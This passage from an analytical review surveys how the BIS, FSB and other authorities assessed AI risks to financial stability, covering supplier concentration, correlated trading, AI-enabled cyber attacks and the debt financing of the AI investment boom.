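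The members did not agree on what counts as AI. Firms also classified the same thing differently. For example, one bank might report a model it had bought and then modified as a third-party model, while another might report such a model as its own. These differences make it hard to compare countries, or to measure dependence on outside suppliers even within one country.

The FSB recommended two kinds of indicator. Direct indicators measure a vulnerability itself, while proxies, such as patents, job advertisements and technology spending, only hint at it. For provider concentration it could suggest several direct ones, which match the conditions in its 2024 report:

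- the number of critical AI services that depend on one provider or a group of connected providers;
- the cost of switching to another provider, and the time it takes;
- the number of systemically important institutions whose critical operations rely on outside AI services.

The report's case study applied these ideas to generative AI. It divided the supply chain into chips, computing infrastructure, training data, pre-trained models and applications, using a framework from a BIS paper by Leonardo Gambacorta and Vatsala Shreeti. Authorities had made more progress here than on other vulnerabilities because they already monitored banks' suppliers. But few asked which AI services were critical, and the FSB found little evidence that any had studied in depth whether firms could replace them. Pre-trained models are harder to monitor because a bank can often use one without a formal contract with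 its developer, so a regulator who looks only at outsourcing contracts would miss that dependency.

The best public figures came from the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority. In their 2024 survey, third parties had implemented 33% of the AI uses that British financial firms reported, up from 17% in 2022. The three most frequently named model providers accounted for 44% of all mentions of model providers, up from 18%. The top three cloud providers accounted for about three-quarters of mentions of cloud providers.

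Firms rated only about 16% of the third-party uses as highly important to their business. Multiplying this by the third-party share of all reported uses suggests that roughly 5% of the total were both external and highly important. An immediate crisis from a failed AI provider therefore looks unlikely, at least in Britain in 2024, though the firms rated importance themselves. The rise in the other figures matters more than their level for judging where the system will be in a few years.

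The FSB had no direct indicator for market correlations, and it acknowledged that there was still little empirical evidence that AI-driven correlations affected real markets. One of its proxies is the number of firms that use each popular model or training dataset. This number would show shared dependence, but not the kind of shift in trading that Li and Bandyopadhyay found.

Another approach is to look for statistical links between AI use and market prices. The FSB mentioned a 2024 working paper that examined trading during ChatGPT outages, which are useful to study because their timing probably has little to do with the stock market. The paper found links between outages and trading volume, the variability of returns, and the gap between buying and selling prices. This is evidence that investors use the chatbot when they trade, but it does not establish that their trades are alike, as the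 argument about herding requires.

The FSB offered even less on misalignment. It could not name specific indicators because methods for finding and correcting misaligned systems were poorly developed. Sibel Oezcan (2025) of the FSB's secretariat still described the growth of AI in finance as "not yet transformational" in a presentation in Helsinki that November.

### From monitoring to guidance for firms

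In June 2026 the FSB (2026) proposed "a menu of 12 sound practices" for firms' boards and senior managers. *Financial Stability Board publishes report on ‘sound’ AI practices for financial institutions* (2026), a summary by the law firm Orrick, lists board oversight, model selection, data governance, explainability and human oversight among them. The FSB invited comments until 22 July. Lai (2026) reported in *FSB releases guidance for responsible AI adoption* that the version released in October also contained 12 practices.

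The FSB argued that responsible adoption by firms reduces risk for the whole system. That is plausible for model risk, where each firm can test its own models and keep people in charge of important decisions. It is less convincing for correlated markets. A bank and its competitors could all follow the 12 practices and choose the same excellent, well-tested model, and no board could spot this from inside its own firm.

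### A European ranking and a BIS synthesis

Neither the BIS nor the FSB had ranked the ways in which AI might cause trouble. Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, did so for the scientific committee that advises the European Systemic Risk Board, the EU body that watches for threats to the financial system as a whole. They named five sources of systemic risk that exist with or without AI:

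- liquidity mismatches, where a firm promises cash faster than it can sell its assets;
- common exposures;
- links between institutions;
- services that nobody else can provide;
- borrowing.

They then listed, in order of importance, 11 features of AI that could make these worse. Difficulty of monitoring came first, followed by concentration among providers, model uniformity, excessive trust in AI, and speed. Malicious use came seventh.

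Putting monitoring first fits the FSB's experience in 2025. The 2024 reports put less emphasis on excessive trust in AI, which also concerned Danielsson and Uthemann. Cecchetti and colleagues added that such trust could lead people to take larger risks. They also warned that trouble could start outside finance, for example if an AI system running an electricity grid or telephone network failed and paralysed digital payments and trading. The ranking is a judgement that drew on literature including the BIS annual report and work by Aldasoro and colleagues and the FSB.

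Their policy proposals were bolder than the FSB's. They suggested adjusting the capital and cash reserves that banks must hold, strengthening circuit breakers, changing the rules on insider trading, and labelling financial products that use AI. They also wanted AI providers and users to bear some of the losses they might cause. Most of these measures would need data that authorities still lacked. For example, a regulator cannot sensibly raise a bank's capital requirement for its use of AI without some measure of the risk that AI adds.

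A month later Tao Zhang (2026), the BIS's chief representative for Asia and the Pacific, combined the work of the BIS and the FSB in a Hong Kong speech titled *The financial stability implications of artificial intelligence and digital finance*. He gave his personal views and also covered tokenisation, which means recording assets such as securities or deposits in digital form, often on a shared ledger.

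Zhang named three ways AI can threaten financial stability. It can speed up trading and intensify price movements, which strains markets in a crisis. Dependence on a few suppliers can turn a technical failure or cyber attack into a problem for the whole system. Similar models and data can lead institutions to react to shocks in similar ways, which spreads and amplifies the stress. His list of supplier dependencies (specialised hardware, cloud services, outside data and pre-trained models) closely matches the FSB's 2024 list. By this point the two bodies were drawing on each other's ideas.

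Zhang said these risks were "not fundamentally new", but that technology could increase their intensity, speed and complexity. Greater intensity means more firms suffer from the same shock. Greater speed leaves authorities less time to respond, and greater complexity makes it harder for them to see what is happening. Familiar risks can therefore become much more dangerous, as runs do in Danielsson and Uthemann's model once AI lets investors act faster.

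The description fits Zhang's three channels well, because each has a precedent in computerised trading or in earlier failures of shared technology. He did not discuss AI agents or misalignment.

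## The turn in 2026 to AI cyber attacks and debt-financed AI investment

Most of the risks Zhang described arise when banks and funds use AI. In 2026, BIS economists wrote more about two dangers that would exist even if no financial firm used AI. Criminals and hostile governments can use AI to break into banks and payment systems, and investors can lose money on the companies that build AI.

### Cyber attacks: from the 2024 survey to Mythos

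In January 2024 the BIS surveyed central banks' heads of information security about generative AI, and Aldasoro, Doerr and colleagues (2024) reported the 32 responses in *Generative artificial intelligence and cyber security in central banking*. Most respondents (71%) already used the technology. Asked whether AI would bring their organisations more benefits than risks, 19% agreed completely, 56% agreed partly and 6% disagreed. They most often named better detection of attacks as a benefit. They worried most about leaks of confidential data, fraudsters who trick staff, and attacks through flaws unknown to the software's developer.

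The respondents were judging much weaker models than today's, and the question was about their own central banks. The survey had no question about whether the financial system would be safer once attackers had the same tools.

On 7 April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that can find flaws in software, work out how to exploit them and carry out multi-step attacks. Anthropic gave access only to selected partners. *A Mythos moment?* (Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues, 2026), a BIS Bulletin published in July, summarised tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute. On expert-level tasks, in which a model must find and exploit a planted flaw, Mythos succeeded 68.6% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reached 71.4% a few weeks later. Each model also took over an entire simulated company network in some of its ten attempts. Developers have since released stronger models.

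Hacking suits AI models unusually well because after each step of an attack, the target's computers return logs or error messages that show whether it worked. A model can use these to correct itself without human help. AI attacks are also cheap. Aldasoro and colleagues estimated that a full attack uses about 100 million tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. This would cost $5,000–10,000 with Mythos and as little as $50–100 with the cheapest models, though cheaper models will probably fail more often.

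Defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws first. But they have to close every way in, because an attacker needs only one. As an invented example, suppose a bank runs 1,000 systems, each with an independent 99.9% chance of being secure. The chance that all of them are secure is about 37%. If AI helps attackers more and each system's chance falls to 99.7%, the chance for the whole bank falls to about 5%. If AI helps defenders more and each system's chance rises to 99.99%, the chance for the whole bank rises to about 90%. Small shifts in the balance between attack and defence can therefore greatly change how secure a bank is, and nobody yet knows which way the balance will move.

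The BIS adopted the warning as its own in June, when its *Annual Economic Report 2026* said that frontier models, the most advanced available, make cyber attacks cheaper and faster. In September its Financial Stability Institute, which supports financial supervisors, published *When machines attack*, which describes these models as a game changer. The FSB had already listed cyber attacks among the four vulnerabilities it identified in 2024. In 2026 its chair, Andrew Bailey, told the G20's finance ministers and central bank governors that frontier AI had become one of the most significant emerging risks to financial stability, according to FStech's *Andrew Bailey warns frontier AI could accelerate cyber threats*.

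### How an attack on one firm becomes systemic

Most cyber attacks, even expensive ones, mainly hurt the victim. If a bank's website goes down for a day, its customers wait or pay some other way. An attack becomes systemic when no other firm can provide the victim's services, or when people lose trust in firms that weren't attacked.

Payment systems and clearing houses are the obvious cases of the former, since a country may have only one or two of each. If a payment system stops, a bank that was expecting $1 billion in the morning may be unable to make its afternoon payments. The firms waiting for that money then run short as well. Every bank now has a reason to hold on to its cash, even though nobody has made a bad loan. Corrupted records can be worse than an outage, because restarting the system does not help until someone has established which balances are right. Aldasoro and colleagues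 noted that disruptions to these platforms can be hard to detect and undo.

A cyber attack on one bank can damage confidence in others, even if other banks could replace its services. Depositors cannot see which software their bank runs, so if one bank admits that hackers got in through a widely used program, customers of other banks may withdraw their money as a precaution. These withdrawals can cause a sound bank to run out of cash.

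AI makes both outcomes more likely if it lets attackers hit many firms at once. The IMF's *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector* (2026) identifies the main danger as a larger "blast radius", meaning that a breach does more damage and spreads further through shared infrastructure and common suppliers. Skilled hackers are scarce, which has limited how many banks they can attack in the same week, but AI models can be copied and so are not scarce in the same way. Infosecurity Magazine's *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks* reported that the FSB has told financial firms and their technology suppliers to prepare for disruption at several firms at once.

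### Recorded flaws and actual breaches

The main American database of software flaws gained about seven critical entries a day in 2018–21 and ten a day in 2022–25. Aldasoro and colleagues counted almost 20 a day between 1 April and 18 May 2026. The number of security bugs Firefox's developers fixed each month also rose sixfold that spring.

These figures are ambiguous. A rising count may mean that software is getting safer, because researchers and developers who want to fix a flaw often report it themselves. The count also grows with the amount of software in the world.

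Records of actual break-ins come closer to measuring harm. Aldasoro and colleagues cited one global estimate that confirmed data breaches jumped in 2025 and that automated breaches became more common. The jump came before Anthropic announced Mythos, so the newest models cannot have caused it. The records are also incomplete and contain little information about which tools the attackers used, because attackers do not disclose them.

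The ESRB's *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026) likewise acknowledged that data on real-world use of these models were limited, but said the evidence consistently showed that they can discover large numbers of flaws, many of them severe. So far there is strong evidence that the models have become more capable, but little that they have increased harm to the financial system.

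Aldasoro and colleagues argued for public action on economic grounds. A bank that searches for flaws in software it shares with 49 competitors pays for the whole search but gets perhaps a fiftieth of the benefit, so it will search too little. They suggested that authorities coordinate these searches, help defenders get new models before attackers do, rehearse attacks that come through a supplier, and share information across borders. Geopolitics may prevent some of that sharing.

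### AI as something finance pays for

In a June 2024 BIS working paper, Aldasoro and colleagues had set out two scenarios for how AI might affect banks through the rest of the economy. In the optimistic one, AI raises productivity moderately and makes debts easier to service. In the disruptive one, AI agents quickly learn to do almost all human work. Workers lose their incomes and default on their loans. New companies built around AI take revenue from older ones, which default too. Very fast growth could push up interest rates, and governments that depend on taxing wages could struggle with their own debts.

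Their precedent was the mechanisation of American farming in the 1920s. It displaced more than 10% of the country's workforce from agriculture and led to widespread mortgage defaults, which they considered an important factor in the crisis of 1929. They added that the data for 2024 showed no disruption on that scale.

In this scenario, banks suffer because AI works extremely well. The concern in 2026 is almost the opposite, that AI will earn too little to justify what companies have spent on it. Both could happen together. The BIS's 2026 report described a "demand bottleneck", in which automation reduces workers' income, so they buy less, until further investment in AI is no longer profitable.

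Job losses were still limited in 2026. The July Bulletin *AI and the global economy* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026) found that from the third quarter of 2023 to the third quarter of 2025, employment grew about 0.8 percentage points less in the American sectors most exposed to AI than in the least exposed ones. Other differences between these sectors might explain a gap of that size.

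### Why companies might invest too much

The BIS expected the five largest hyperscalers, the companies that run the biggest cloud data centres, to spend over $1 trillion on AI in 2025 and 2026 combined. It suggested they were spending so much partly because they believed only a few companies would dominate the market.

Rungcharoenkitkul (2026), in *The AI investment race*, a BIS working paper, modelled this as a contest. A much simpler textbook contest, with invented numbers, shows the logic. Five companies compete for revenue of $1 trillion, and each one's share of the revenue equals its share of total investment:

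profit of company *i* = $1 trillion × (investment of *i* ÷ total investment) − investment of *i*

Each company does best by investing $160 billion if the others do the same. It then receives $200 billion in revenue and makes a profit of $40 billion. If one company alone halved its investment, its revenue would fall to about $111 billion and its profit to $31 billion. Together the companies spend $800 billion, though their total revenue would be the same if they all spent half as much. If total revenue turns out to be $500 billion instead of $1 trillion, each company loses $60 billion.

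This example leaves out the better AI models and higher revenue that some of the extra spending presumably creates. Rungcharoenkitkul's own model adds debt and financial ties between the companies. He found that a larger boom leads to a deeper bust, and that a bust is more likely when companies race to commit money early by borrowing.

### From cash flow to bonds and private credit

A company's free cash flow is the cash its business generates minus what it spends on buildings and equipment. A company that generates $100 billion and invests $60 billion has $40 billion left over. If it doubles its investment to $120 billion, it is $20 billion short and has to borrow, sell new shares or draw on its savings.

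Large technology companies used to have plenty of spare cash and little debt. *Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026), a Bulletin published in January, reported that their AI investment had outgrown their free cash flow. Selling shares would have been slow and costly, so they turned to debt.

According to the July Bulletin, AI firms raised $243 billion by issuing bonds in 2025, up from $79 billion in 2023. Their share of all bond issuance by non-financial companies rose from roughly 4% to 8%, while the total grew from about $2.1 trillion to $3.0 trillion. AI-related firms also borrowed through private credit, meaning loans from funds and other non-bank lenders outside public bond markets. Their outstanding loans of this kind grew from almost nothing in 2016 to $200 billion in 2025, or 8% of all private credit loans. The January Bulletin counted "big data" and cloud companies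 as AI firms in its private credit calculations, so some of this money probably has little to do with training or running AI models. It projected that the total would reach $300–600 billion by 2030, based on forecasts of AI investment.

Aldasoro and colleagues also found that AI borrowers paid 6.2 percentage points above the benchmark interest rate on these loans, while other borrowers paid 6.1, so lenders seemed to regard AI as an average risk. But shareholders valued AI companies as if they would be extraordinarily profitable. The researchers concluded that either lenders were underestimating the risk or shareholders were overestimating the profits.

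Comparing AI companies' loan rates with their share prices gives a reason to examine lending standards, but does not prove that either market is wrong. A lender earns nothing extra when a borrower becomes ten times more valuable, so a company with an average chance of default and a small chance of enormous profits could deserve both an ordinary interest rate and a high share price. The average private credit loan to an AI firm was also only $169 million, which suggests that many of the borrowers were far smaller than the companies whose share prices had soared.

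### Circular financing and hidden borrowing

Some of the money invested in AI returns to the investor as revenue. A chip maker might invest $10 billion in an AI laboratory that agrees to spend $10 billion on its chips. The chip maker's sales rise, although no outside customer has paid for anything. Financing a customer is not inherently wrong, and the deal makes sense if the laboratory later finds enough paying users. If it does not, the chip maker loses future orders and the value of its stake at once. The BIS found that such arrangements, together with data centre leases, accounted for a sizeable share of the sector's financing and expected revenue.

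In a typical lease deal, an outside company borrows to build a data centre and rents it to a hyperscaler on a long contract with an exit clause. The hyperscaler keeps the debt off its own accounts. If it uses the exit clause, the outside company still owes the money and has to find another tenant for a highly specialised building. The BIS's *Financing the AI infrastructure boom*, a short article by staff economists in the March 2026 Quarterly Review, called these arrangements "shadow borrowing". Private credit funds and insurers provide much of the money, and banks support the deals with credit lines, so a regulator who looks only at banks' direct loans to AI companies would underestimate how much the banks could lose.

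### From disappointed returns to tighter credit

The 2026 report traced how a disappointment about AI could spread to companies that have nothing to do with it:

1. AI earns less than expected, and hyperscalers cut their spending on data centres.
2. Construction and equipment firms lose orders. Many of them have weak finances and struggle to repay their debts.
3. Share prices fall. A lower share price implies a thinner cushion between what a company owns and what it owes, so lenders see a higher risk of default and charge more.
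4. Credit becomes scarcer for other companies too, especially for the smaller firms that borrow from private credit funds.
5. Those firms cut investment and jobs.

A fall in share prices would also make households poorer, which might lead them to spend less. AI firms' share of the American stock market's value rose from 24% to 40% between 2022 and 2025, according to the July Bulletin, and American shares make up about 64% of the global index that the BIS used.

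Some early signs of strain had appeared by June. The cost of insuring certain AI firms' debt against default had risen somewhat. Investors were asking for their money back from private credit funds open to the general public, and some of these funds sold assets to pay them, although their contracts did not require it. Direct lending funds, the main providers of private credit, had quadrupled their loans to the AI and information technology sectors in five years, to about 15% of their portfolios. But Aldasoro and colleagues had pointed out in January that most private credit funds lock in investors for about four to eight years. A run could therefore directly hit only part of the market.

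### Did the BIS compare AI with 2008?

The headline of The Next Web's *The BIS warns an AI bust could hit credit markets* (2026) described the possible damage as hitting "as hard as the 2008 financial crisis". The BIS did cite 2008, but as one of two precedents for share prices and corporate credit falling sharply together, which it said happens rarely. The other was March 2020, when investors rushed to sell assets for cash as the pandemic spread. The BIS said that a new repricing of risk, caused by an AI bust or by higher interest rates, had the potential to be "similarly disruptive". The two precedents imply very different amounts of damage, because central banks calmed the markets within weeks in 2020. The BIS did not say which was more likely, or how likely either was.

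The Next Web also linked chip makers' stakes in AI laboratories to the danger of borrowers pledging the same asset more than once. In the report, this warning directly follows the description of data centre leases, where it makes more sense because a building can serve as collateral.

Fortune (2026) emphasised, and accurately reported, the BIS's comparisons of the AI investment boom with the canal mania of the 1830s, the British railway bubble of the 1840s and the dotcom crash. The BIS also named the American boom of the late 1920s, and said that all four episodes began with a real technological breakthrough and ended in recession. These cases cannot show how often booms end badly, because the list includes only booms that did.

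### The case for calm

In January, Aldasoro and colleagues had judged the risks to financial stability "moderate". Investment in American data centres and chip factories was about 1% of GDP, half the size of the increase in technology investment during the dotcom boom. Japan's commercial property boom of the 1980s was more than five times as large relative to the economy. The average private credit fund had only about 5% of its loans in AI. But the size of a boom is evidently a poor guide to the damage that follows. Of the six earlier investment booms they compared, the dotcom boom was one of the smaller ones, yet it was followed by the sharpest slowdown in growth.

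By June the BIS's *Global economic pressure points call for policy discipline*, the press release for its annual report, described AI financing as "increasingly leveraged". The report still credited AI with helping the world economy withstand higher tariffs, and cited estimates that AI investment had added about one percentage point to American growth in 2025. The economy would lose that support if the investment stopped.

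Hernández de Cos took a similar position in his Mumbai speech in September. Reuters' *AI boom poses new financial stability risks, BIS head says* quotes him as saying, after recalling the railway and dotcom booms, "I do not say that this is where the AI boom must lead." It also reports his view that the scale and speed of the investment warranted "some caution" and that much of the financing was "opaque and interconnected".

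Most of the BIS's proposals for dealing with this are not specific to AI. In the 2026 report, it asked governments to finish introducing the Basel III rules on bank capital, to apply comparable standards to funds and other non-bank lenders that take similar risks, and to collect detailed data on private credit and its links with banks. Regulators would need that data to find out who would bear the losses if a large AI borrower defaulted.
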